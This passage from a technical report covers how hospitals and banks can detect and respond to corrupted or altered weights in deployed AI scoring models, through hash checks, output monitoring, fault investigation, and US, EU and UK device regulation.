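| Signature on the file | Changes to the file since signing | Flips in memory, wrong arithmetic, damage before signing | One hash of the file per load | Until the next verification |
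| Hardware attestation | Changed firmware or measured software | Flips in memory, wrong arithmetic | Supported hardware and a verifier | Until the next launch |
| Periodic hash of GPU memory | Lasting changes to any weight | Wrong arithmetic, damage before the reference hash | At 1 GB/s, 0.05 seconds for 51 MB or 140 seconds for 140 GB | Half the interval on average |
| Weight checks during inference | Most flips in the protected weights | Wrong arithmetic, flips in unprotected layers | Under 1% more time in one simulation | None |
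| Checksummed multiplication | Large arithmetic errors, and large weight changes if the original sums are stored | Small errors | About 6% to 13% more time | None |
| Known cases | Any fault that changes a test result | Faults that the cases don't reach | 228 runs for a 99% chance if 2% of decisions change | About 44 scans if spread through the day |
| Second copy, every case | Faults that make the two results differ | Faults common to both copies | Twice the computing | None |
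| Second copy, 1% of cases | The same, in the sampled cases | Faults common to both copies, most one-off errors | 1% more computing | About 5,000 payments if 2% of decisions change |

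## Monitoring decisions in service and responding to a fault

Hashes and known-case tests check the system at chosen moments, while monitoring uses the scores it gives to real mammograms and payments in everyday use, and later the outcomes of those cases. Monitoring doesn't require access to the weights, and it can also reveal faults in the inputs or the surrounding software. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

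### What outputs show without the right answers

The simplest thing to monitor is how often the model runs. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software alerts staff daily to crashes and high memory use. Once a week, the team compares the number of runs with control limits, which mark the range of normal variation. Once a year, it reviews each algorithm with its users.

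The weekly count of scans processed fell to zero for two algorithms. In one case the label on a type of scan had changed, and in the other a change to the technical infrastructure had cut off the supply of images. Neither fault was in the weights, and the count would not have changed if a model with damaged weights had still processed every scan.

Invalid outputs are almost as easy to count. They include missing scores, NaN, values outside the permitted range and long runs of identical scores. There are normally almost none, so even a few are worth investigating. A bank with a tree model should also log the total of the leaf values before the model converts it into a score. A range check on that total would catch the damaged leaf from the earlier example the first time a payment reached it.

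The share of cases an AI flags can reveal a fault even when its scores are still valid. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026) ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British screening sites without letting it influence care. Outcomes were not yet known, so they monitored the share of women the AI would have recalled for tests. After about two weeks, the AI's rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They changed the AI's threshold, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

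Kelly and colleagues attribute the high rates partly to newer scanners and to the eight years between deployment and the data used to set the threshold. If altered weights had been the cause, changing the threshold would have brought the number of flags back to normal while the model still flagged the wrong women. An operator should therefore verify the weights before adjusting a threshold.

### The population stability index

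The flag rate depends on a single threshold. The population stability index (PSI) compares the whole distribution of scores with that of a reference period. The operator divides the scores into bands and calculates

PSI = sum over all bands of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is a band's current share of cases and q is its share in the reference period. A band adds nothing if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if the share has risen or fallen. Suppose a fault lowers many of the scores in a screening programme:

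| Score | Reference share | This week's share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 0.022 |
| 4 to 7 | 35.0% | 30.0% | 0.008 |
| 8 to 9 | 17.8% | 15.0% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 7.2% | 5.0% | 0.008 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.043 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that financial firms typically use 0.2 as well. A PSI of 0.043 is below all of these thresholds, even though the share of examinations that score 10, and so get a second reader, has fallen by 30%.

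A limit based on the number of cases works better. With four bands and 593 examinations a week, as in the MASAI example, the PSI would stay below about 0.013 in 95% of weeks if only chance were affecting it, provided the reference sample is much larger. The value of 0.043 is well above that limit. For a bank with ten bands and a million payments a day, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.00002, which trivial changes in shopping habits would exceed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for a changed distribution was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. A bank therefore needs a limit based on its own past variation.

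The formula also fails when a band is empty, because the PSI becomes infinite. This happens if a fault stops the model from ever giving a score of 10, so the monitoring software should raise an alarm in that case and not discard the result as an error. The narrow fault in the mammography example lowers the flag rate by only 0.12 percentage points. If the two bands are flagged and unflagged, the PSI is about 0.00002, which is too small to exceed any usable limit.

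### Adding up small changes

A weekly comparison starts over each week, so it can miss a moderate change that persists. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from case to case. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method from industrial quality control for very large datasets at American Express.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested CUSUM charts on two commercial chest X-ray products at a British hospital trust. They first estimated how likely each product was to report a finding, such as an enlarged aorta, given the patient's age and sex. They then charted whether the odds of reporting it had doubled or halved. They set the alarm limits by simulation so that a stable product would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm on each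 chart.

For a mammography model that normally flags 7.2% of examinations, a chart designed to detect a halving of the odds of flagging would add 0.037 for each unflagged examination and subtract 0.656 for each flagged one. At the normal rate, its running total tends to fall by about 1.3 per 100 examinations, and the chart resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. If the odds halve, the total rises by about 1.1 per 100 examinations instead and eventually crosses the limit.

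Across 898 X-rays, the rates at which the two products reported most findings remained stable. One product reported one finding more often than expected and two other findings less often, and the second product reported one finding more often. The vendors did not update either product during the study. Luis and colleagues warn that some of these deviations may be due to chance, because they ran many charts without adjusting for the number of charts. A hospital running 20 charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the monitoring period, should expect about one.

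### Disagreement with other models and with radiologists

A second copy of the same model should give the same scores. An independently trained model often disagrees with the first even when neither has a fault, but it can reveal errors that two copies would share. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used five such models to check a commercial AI that detects bleeding in the brain, without needing access to its weights.

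At least one of the five models disagreed with the commercial AI on 1,302 of 2,919 CT studies (45%). The commercial AI was wrong in 454 of these, so most of the disagreements were false alarms. In another 138 studies (about 5% of the total), all six models gave the same wrong answer, usually because the bleeding was very subtle or something else closely resembled it.

Altered weights could also make the AI miss obvious bleeding, on which the five other models usually agree. The number of scans on which all five contradict the AI should therefore be a better warning of a fault than the total number of disagreements. The five models must be trained first. Fang and colleagues used 18,370 studies and found that the benefit levelled off only after about 10,000.

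The AI's decisions can also be compared with those of radiologists. In a Moscow programme described in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, radiologists disagreed with the AI in 20.8% of 8,406 responses. At that rate, 593 examinations a week would produce about 123 disagreements, give or take about 10 by chance. A fault that changed 2% of the AI's decisions would add at most 12, which is close to the chance variation, so disagreement with radiologists can quickly reveal a fault that changes many decisions but not one that changes only a few.

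Readers' behaviour can also change over time. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two sites to accept or reject AI findings on 180 X-rays over three months. Agreement stayed level at one site, but at the other the odds of accepting the AI's findings rose by about 8% per session. Those readers may have learned when to trust the AI or begun to rely on it too much, and the researchers could not tell which. In either case, growing acceptance of its findings could mask a fault that would otherwise increase disagreement.

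If no radiologist reads the scans, the AI's results can't be compared with a radiologist's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that an AI reports as normal. This would work well for detecting a broad failure. But in the mammography example, the fault raises the number of cancers among unflagged examinations only from about 1.0 to 2.3 per 1,000. Detecting that would take about 5,000 extra readings, even if the radiologists found every cancer.

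### Answers that arrive late

To measure sensitivity, an operator needs to know which cases were cancers or frauds. If a reader recalls a woman whom the model did not flag, a biopsy may confirm her cancer within weeks. If neither the model nor a reader notices a cancer, it may appear only between screenings or at the next one. Kelly and colleagues waited 39 months for outcomes in the retrospective part of their study because British women are normally screened every three years.

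Banks learn of missed fraud mainly when customers dispute payments. Some customers do this within days, but *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* puts the usual delay at 30 to 180 days. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its confirmed outcome the "blind period".

A simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how much late labels can delay a warning. The precision of a mental-health model (the share of flagged cases that are true cases) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without labels gave a reliable warning. A monitor with immediate labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm came several simulation steps later, each about 1.7 days long. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, the simulation ended without an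 alarm.

Solozobov describes confidence-based performance estimation, which estimates a model's accuracy before the labels arrive by treating its scores as true probabilities. If a model gives 100 scans a score of 0.02 each, the method predicts that two of them are true cases. But if an altered weight has lowered the score of an obvious cancer from 0.93 to 0.02, the method uses the wrong score and underestimates the number of missed cancers. It is therefore unsuitable as the main safeguard against altered weights.

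Another approach, PRODEM, uses a separate model to predict when a fraud detector's performance is declining. According to Solozobov, its developers tested it on Mastercard data, but it works only at monthly intervals. That is too slow to limit losses from a sudden fault.

### How long it takes to detect a fall in sensitivity

Suppose a mammography model's sensitivity falls from 85% to 65%, as in the earlier example. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model is sound. The approximate number of confirmed cancers needed is

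n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁))²

where p₀ is the normal sensitivity and p₁ the reduced one. The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. With sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.65, n is 24.4, so the operator needs 25 cancers. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that means about 4,200 examinations, or seven weeks in the MASAI example. The formula is slightly optimistic for such small numbers. An exact calculation gives 28 cancers, with an alarm if the model has missed at least 8 of them.

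These figures assume that the operator eventually learns of every cancer. If the hospital counts only cancers confirmed within a few weeks, it leaves out those that both the model and the radiologists miss, so the model looks better than it is. If radiologists find half the cancers that the model misses, sensitivity appears to fall from 92% to 79%. Detecting this smaller change takes about 37 confirmed cancers, or 7,500 examinations.

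The same formula works for the flag rate. Detecting a fall from 7.20% to 7.08% takes about 285,000 examinations. If the model normally flagged 10% of women, detecting the same 0.12-percentage-point fall would take about 385,000.

| What the hospital monitors | Examinations needed | Time at 593 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, using all cancers | 4,200 | 7 weeks, plus up to about 3 years for outcomes |
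| Sensitivity, using cancers confirmed early | 7,500 | 13 weeks, plus a few weeks for biopsies |
| Random reading of 10% of unflagged examinations | 54,000 | 21 months |
| Flag rate | 285,000 | 9 years |

Using the early cancers is the best of these options, even though they overstate sensitivity, because waiting two years for more complete outcomes could leave another 74 women with cancer unflagged. Estimating sensitivity precisely takes more data than detecting a large fall. Kelly and colleagues calculate that an estimate within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found by screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The known-case test, with 18 cancers, would almost certainly detect the same fault in under a minute.

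For the example bank, the delay in confirming frauds matters much more than the number of cases needed. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 50% takes only 35 confirmed frauds, and that many occur in less than an hour. But if the bank waits 30 days for disputes, an extra 6,000 frauds will get through, at a cost of $600,000.

The bank can detect the fault sooner by comparing how many disputes each day's payments attract within a week. The period must be the same for every day because older payments have had more time to attract disputes. Suppose customers dispute 10% of missed frauds within a week. A normal day's payments would then lead to about 30 disputes in that time, and the altered model would raise this to about 50. Chance usually changes the number by only five or six, so the bank could detect the fault after about a week.

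### Telling corruption from drift

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that a monitor that tracks only the error rate may not distinguish corruption from drift. The paper deals with corrupted inputs, but the same reasoning applies to altered weights. Retraining is the wrong remedy for corruption, so such a monitor shouldn't trigger retraining automatically.

The pattern of the problem usually helps to identify its cause:

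| Cause | Onset | Where it appears | Scores on stored cases | Effect of reloading the same file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in memory | Sudden | One machine | May change | Problem disappears, but may return if a cell is weak |
| Defective processor | Sudden or intermittent | One machine | May change, perhaps only at times | Problem remains |
| Damaged model file | When the file is loaded | Every machine that loaded it | May change | Problem remains |
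| Software or settings change | When the change is made | Every machine with the change | May change | Problem remains |
| Drift | Usually gradual | Wherever the inputs have changed | Same as before | Problem remains |

A sudden onset doesn't prove corruption, since a new scanner can have the same effect. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI's recall rate was 6.3% with one scanner model and 10.9% with a newer one from the same manufacturer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each of three devices reduced flagged mammograms by nearly a third. The hospital should therefore check the rates for each scanner as well as for each computer running the model.

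Comparing servers is especially useful at a bank because a holiday or a new kind of fraud affects them all, so a change in only one suggests a fault. Suppose ten servers each score a random tenth of the bank's million daily payments, and each normally flags about 500 a day. If one server's sensitivity falls from 70% to 50%, its count drops to about 480, but the count typically varies by about 22 by chance. The bank would need eight or nine days to detect the difference with 80% power, which is slower than checking a hash but faster than waiting a month for disputes. If a faulty leaf in a decision tree declined every payment that reached it, that server's count would rise to more than 2,000, and the fault would be obvious within minutes.

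Monitoring the inputs can also help separate the two causes. Solozobov introduced artificial drift into a public set of about 590,000 transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The monitors detected every change that affected the inputs. They missed the changes where different payments became fraudulent but the inputs looked the same, which no monitor could have detected without labels.

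Altering a model's weights does not change its inputs, so monitoring the inputs alone will never reveal the alteration. An unaltered model gives the same scores to the same inputs, but an altered one may not. If the scores shift and the inputs do not, the operator should suspect the model, the software or the hardware before suspecting a real change in the patients or transactions.

Reloading the model is an informative test if the operator runs the same stored cases before and after. Comparing one day's patients with the next day's gives much weaker evidence, since the patients differ. Someone should save the contents of memory before the operator reloads the model.

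### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Large technology companies can also take weeks to find such faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that worsened some answers from its Claude language models in August and September 2025. The faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed them.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the system sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed work made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user's later messages often went to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September.

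The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI processors. It occasionally made the models produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or make obvious errors in computer code. It lasted from 25 August to 2 September.

The third was a fault in the compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for the processor. A step that should have found the most likely next words sometimes returned completely wrong ones. It failed only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could work once and fail the next time on the same question. Turning on debugging tools could change the result. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault, but engineers removed that workaround in late August.

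Anthropic tested its models with benchmarks and spot checks, and released changes to a small group first. It gives several reasons why these checks failed. The benchmark results were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the scores did not reflect the problems users noticed. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so user reports looked inconsistent. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's change.

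An average over all servers also dilutes a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a tester needs 373 random requests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, and the test must then recognise the worse answer. At 16%, 18 requests are enough for the same chance. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It also credits user reports with helping to isolate the faults. Models used by hospitals and banks usually return a score, which is easier to compare exactly than a written answer. Hospitals and banks can also give radiologists and investigators a simple way to report strange results that automatically records the time and the machine.

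### Stopping the model and keeping the evidence

The operator should first stop using the suspect machine. Other machines that pass their checks can take over its work. If the cause might be a shared file or software update, the operator should stop all the machines. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that hospitals assign responsibility for monitoring and set "stop rules" in advance. For example, an unexplained hash mismatch could stop a machine immediately, while a high PSI could start an investigation.

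The fallback needs enough staff. A screening programme can return to having two radiologists read every mammogram, but if the AI had reduced the number of readings by 44%, as it did in MASAI, this would increase the radiologists' reading work by nearly 80%. At the Mayo Clinic, preparing images of the brain's arteries took a median of 19 minutes with an AI outline and 44 minutes when the AI failed. A bank can use an older model or stricter fixed rules, which will catch less fraud or refuse more genuine payments. Practising the fallback would show whether the organisation can sustain it for a day or a week.

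The suspect machine should stay switched on for now. If an attack is possible, staff should disconnect it from the network. They should then save:

- the weights in GPU memory and the model file on disk
- the memory-error counts, system logs, temperatures and software versions
- recent inputs and scores, with the time and machine for each

Ordinary programs can't read another program's GPU memory, so the vendor usually has to provide an export function before a fault occurs. The exported files may contain patient or customer data, so they need the same protection as other records.

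Logs also have to be kept long enough to investigate errors discovered months or years later. Luis and colleagues could not analyse the AI outputs from one of their two sites because the platform had deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days. A cancer missed at screening may not be discovered for two or three years, and a payment may be disputed after six months. A hospital that deletes its logs every month could not connect a late diagnosis with an earlier fault.

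### Finding the cause and replacing the hardware

The next step is to compare the hashes of the saved weights and the model file with trusted records, using a different computer in case an attacker controls the first one. If the file is correct but the weights in memory are not, the fault arose during or after loading. If the file is also wrong, the operator should check every machine that loaded it. If both are correct, the remaining possible causes are the processor, the software and the inputs. Running the same cases on another machine with the same software will help to identify which one is responsible.

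Comparing the weights bit by bit can help identify what changed them. A single changed bit suggests a memory error, though a Rowhammer attack can produce the same result. Thousands of small changes across many layers more likely mean that someone replaced the model or loaded the wrong version. The operator should ask the vendor about unrecorded updates before concluding that an attack occurred.

If the memory or processor is faulty, the operator should restart the model on different hardware. Reloading it on the same card may appear to solve the problem because the weak memory cell now holds a less important weight, or because the processor has cooled down. Before putting the replacement into service, the operator should load a verified file, check its hash in memory and run the known cases. The old card should stay out of service until the supplier has tested it, and the operator should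 note its serial number in the incident record so that it doesn't return unnoticed in another machine.

### Reviewing past decisions and telling people

The operator then reruns past cases on the repaired system, starting from the last check that would have detected the fault. For a changed weight, this is the last hash check that passed. A known-case test counts only if its cases would have revealed the fault. If a processor was miscalculating, a correct hash doesn't show when the errors began, so the review may have to go back to the day the processor entered service.

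A hospital with 200 scans a day can review a month of them in a little over three hours, at two seconds per scan. A bank that needs 47 milliseconds per payment would take 13 hours to rerun one day's million payments on a single machine, but could divide the work among several. The bank can do this only if it stored each payment's inputs at the time, because the customer's recent history will have changed since.

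Comparing the old and new scores gives a list of decisions the fault may have changed. Radiologists should first look at scans that should have been flagged but were not. In a programme with 593 examinations a week, the narrow mammography fault would leave about three such scans unflagged in four weeks. A quick review may prevent harm altogether. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI typically finished within 18 minutes of the screening, while the first human reading came about two days later. A hospital that found the fault within a few hours could correct most of the scores before a radiologist saw them.

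At a bank, the review should start with undetected frauds on cards that are still active, because the fraudster may use those cards again. Staff should also lift any account freezes caused by false alarms. If they can't rerun a case because its inputs are missing, they need to review it by hand or record that the decision remains uncertain.

The operator needs to tell radiologists and fraud investigators about the problem as soon as the machine stops, since they may still be relying on its earlier scores. It also needs to tell patients and customers if the review shows that the fault may have affected their care or money. The operator should inform the vendor too, because the vendor's other customers may have the same damaged file or type of card. Legal deadlines for reporting differ between medicine and finance.

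These messages can go out before the fault is fully explained. On 12 September, Anthropic used its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), to name another affected model and announce that fixes were in place. It published its detailed account five days later. A hospital or bank can likewise begin with the dates affected, the decisions under review and what people should do in the meantime.

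## What medical-device regulators ask for

Medical-device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom requires manufacturers to manage risks, monitor their products after sale and report serious harm. None of the main rules mentions flipped bits in a model's weights, though several cover them in general terms. Some of the texts are advice rather than law, and a vendor can follow much of that advice without checking the weights in memory.

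These rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only a subset of health applications that use AI. That subset includes software that flags possible cancers on a mammogram.

### The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's most general advice on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft, dated January 2025 and marked "Not for implementation". The agency put its completion on the lower-priority B-list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Even the final version will not be binding.

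In the draft, the FDA advises manufacturers to plan how they will monitor a device's performance after sale. It lists possible causes of a decline, including new kinds of patients, changes in how people use the device, and corruption in the data pipeline. Its examples of corruption are missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types, which are all faults in the inputs rather than the model.

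The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most radiology AI reaches the American market this way. The FDA can require a plan for new types of device or as a condition of approval for high-risk ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that an authorised product has a monitoring plan and should ask to see one.

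The draft also gives seven examples of AI risks that a cyberattack could cause or worsen: data poisoning (planting false training data), model theft, model evasion (inputs designed to fool the model), data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift. None involves changing the weights of a finished model in memory. The FDA says the list isn't exhaustive, so a manufacturer can't use it to rule out Rowhammer.

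The FDA also recommends that manufacturers explain any difference between the version of the model they tested and the one they released, which helps an assessor establish which file to take the reference hash from. It also recommends repeatability studies where feasible, which could help set the tolerance of a known-case test.

### Planned changes to a model

Manufacturers sometimes change weights on purpose, for example by retraining a model on images from a new scanner. A manufacturer can describe such changes in advance, and how it will test them, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version dated 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review) explains what to submit. The guidance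 isn't binding, but a manufacturer that goes beyond its authorised plan may need a new submission.

A change control plan covers planned changes, so it doesn't detect bit flips. It can still help an investigator who finds that the weights don't match the record, because an authorised update should have a date, a version number and test results.

### Section 524B and device cybersecurity

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the FDA's final guidance of 3 February 2026, counts a USB or serial port as an ability to connect, so nearly every image-reading workstation would qualify.

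The manufacturer of a cyber device must have a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale. It must provide patches on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also list the device's software components in a software bill of materials. These duties apply when a manufacturer submits a new device or a change that needs FDA review. A product authorised before the law took effect in March 2023 may not be covered until the next such submission.

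These duties fit Rowhammer poorly. The FDA's list of sources that manufacturers can monitor for vulnerabilities includes the US national vulnerability database, which identifies flaws by CVE number. GPUThor has no CVE number, but the FDA also lists researchers as a source, so a manufacturer that follows their work should still learn of the attack.

Patching is a harder problem because the FDA interprets a patch as an action that modifies the device's code, and the weakness is in the memory chips. Turning on ECC changes a setting, so it might not count as a patch, although it would do more good than most patches. The bill of materials doesn't help either, because it lists software but not the graphics card, its memory type or its ECC setting.

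The guidance's nonbinding recommendations on integrity go further than the law. The FDA attributes many cyber incidents to violations of "stored code, stored and operational data, or execution state". Weights in GPU memory are data in use, so "operational data" reasonably includes them. But the detailed advice is narrower. It recommends checking incoming data, protecting settings that affect safety, such as a treatment device's energy output, and verifying the integrity of running code.

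A manufacturer could sign its model file, verify its code during operation and claim to have followed this advice without ever checking the weights after loading them. But the FDA asks manufacturers to protect any data necessary for the device's safety and effectiveness. An imaging model can't be effective without correct weights, so an assessor could reasonably object to the manufacturer's claim.

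In the same guidance, the FDA accepts a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short checksum, as protection against interference and electrical noise, but warns against relying on it for security. A hospital that receives a passing CRC result should treat it as evidence against accidental corruption, not deliberate alteration.

The FDA also recommends designing devices to preserve forensic evidence and store security logs off the device. A function that exports the weights from GPU memory would serve this purpose, although the FDA doesn't specifically suggest one.

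The FDA can refuse to clear a device because of a new threat. The guidance's example is a nursing-station alarm system that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered attack. If the manufacturer's additional test data were inadequate, the FDA would probably find the device not substantially equivalent to its predecessor. A reviewer could apply the same reasoning to an imaging product that runs alongside untrusted programs on a vulnerable GPU, but nothing in the guidance prompts the reviewer to ask about the GPU.

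Industry standards may offer more detail. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, AAMI CR515:2025 contains detailed guidance on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning. Threat modelling is the systematic search for ways someone could attack a system. An assessor can ask whether the vendor's search covered attacks on GPU memory.

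### The FDA's questions about real-world performance

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI devices in use. It also asked where they get their data, what triggers a closer investigation and how they respond when performance declines. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The questions dealt mainly with drift and did not mention altered weights.

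The request for comment has not led to any published guidance on monitoring. On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers monitoring after sale, and invited comments until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces the paper to advisory committee meetings in 2024 and 2025 and does not mention the earlier request for comment. Covington says formal policy could be months or years away.

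Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists periodic re-benchmarking, clinician review of sampled cases, and monitoring for a decline in performance. These measures would help detect altered weights if the FDA adopted them. Re-benchmarking a model in service is a form of known-case test, provided the manufacturer tests the copy that processes patients' images and not a fresh copy in its own laboratory. However, the paper concerns generative AI, whereas most mammography and stroke products are classifiers.

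### The EU Medical Device Regulation

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is binding law, and its safety requirements come closer to addressing hardware faults than Section 524B does. Under Annex I, devices that contain or consist of software must perform repeatably, reliably and as intended. The manufacturer must also take appropriate steps to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risks from a "single fault condition", which in device safety means one abnormal condition or one failed protection.

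A flipped bit on a machine without ECC fits this description well, though the manufacturer could object that the rule is meant for faults in the device itself and that the hospital bought the computer. But Annex I also requires the manufacturer to specify the minimum hardware and security measures needed to run its software as intended, and these should include ECC if correct operation depends on it. An assessor in Europe can therefore ask for the analysis of a single flipped bit and the hardware specification that follows from it.

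Separate provisions in Annex I cover attacks, requiring manufacturers to develop software in line with the state of the art, including information security, and to protect devices against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. Both requirements would apply to a GPU attack by another program.

After selling a device, manufacturers must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. Neither requirement calls for a hash of the model's weights, and a manufacturer might rely on complaints and published studies instead.

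### The AI Act and its date for medical devices

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it. Software that supports diagnosis usually needs such an assessment under the MDR, so nearly all the imaging products considered here would be high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within the system or its surroundings, which covers accidental bit flips and processors that miscalculate. Developers may use backup systems and other redundancy to achieve this. The systems must also resist unauthorised attempts to change their outputs or performance, including Rowhammer attacks.

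The article's specific examples of AI attacks are similar to the FDA's. They include poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and deceptive inputs, but not changes to a finished model in memory. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law without creating duties, comes closer to covering such changes. It describes trained models as possible targets and notes that attackers may exploit the computing infrastructure an AI system runs on.

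Other articles of the Act cover evidence after deployment. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the hospital must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for investigating a cancer missed at screening. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring, but the Act doesn't specify that they include memory-error counts or hashes. Providers must also run a system to monitor whether the product still meets the requirements. For medical devices, they can combine it with the monitoring that the MDR already requires.

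The 2026 Omnibus amended the Act to postpone its high-risk requirements. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. A device on the market before the 2028 date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a hospital could use an older product for years without Article 15 applying to it.

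This could change again. In December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed a revision of the device regulations that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to devices directly, but the Commission would have to take them into account in later rules under device law. Unless such a change takes effect, 2 August 2028 is the date to plan for. The MDR's rule on single faults already applies and doesn't depend on the outcome.

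### The United Kingdom and international principles

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are binding and derive from older EU law. They contain a similar requirement to limit the risks of a single fault in a programmable system but don't mention AI weights. Many devices sold in Great Britain still carry EU marking, so their manufacturers may already have prepared the European analysis. Northern Ireland follows the EU MDR.

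In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator, the MHRA, published ten principles of good machine learning practice. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted a revised set in January 2025. These advisory principles include sound software engineering and security. The seventh, which the FDA cites in its draft guidance, concerns how well the human and the AI perform together. The last is to monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining.

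This seventh principle is somewhat relevant to altered weights, because a manufacturer that relies on radiologists to catch wrong scores should test whether they do. In the reader studies of incorrect AI output, radiologists often failed to catch the errors.

### A risk-file entry for a changed weight

Manufacturers apply their general legal duties to a specific device in a risk file, which records what could go wrong and how they control it. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical-device risks, sets out the method. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The standard is voluntary, but regulators in all three jurisdictions accept it as a way to meet their requirements. American manufacturers also have a legal duty to manage risk, because the FDA's quality rules have incorporated another standard,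 ISO 13485, since 2 February 2026.

An entry for the mammography model in the earlier examples could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Wrong risk score |
| Sequence of events | A bit flips in GPU memory, and the model uses the changed weight until someone reloads it |
| Hazardous situation | An examination with a visible cancer scores 4 instead of 10, so only one radiologist reads it, without marks |
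| Harm | Delayed diagnosis and treatment of cancer |
| Severity | Serious |
| Probability before controls | About one harmful flip per 15,000 installation-years, with ECC off |
| Control by design | ECC on, and a GPU that runs no other programs |
| Protective control | Hash of the weights in GPU memory every minute, with an automatic stop after a mismatch |
| Information for users | Required card and ECC setting, and instructions for returning to two readers |
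| Evidence | ECC setting logged after each restart; 300 random flips in a test copy, all detected within a minute |
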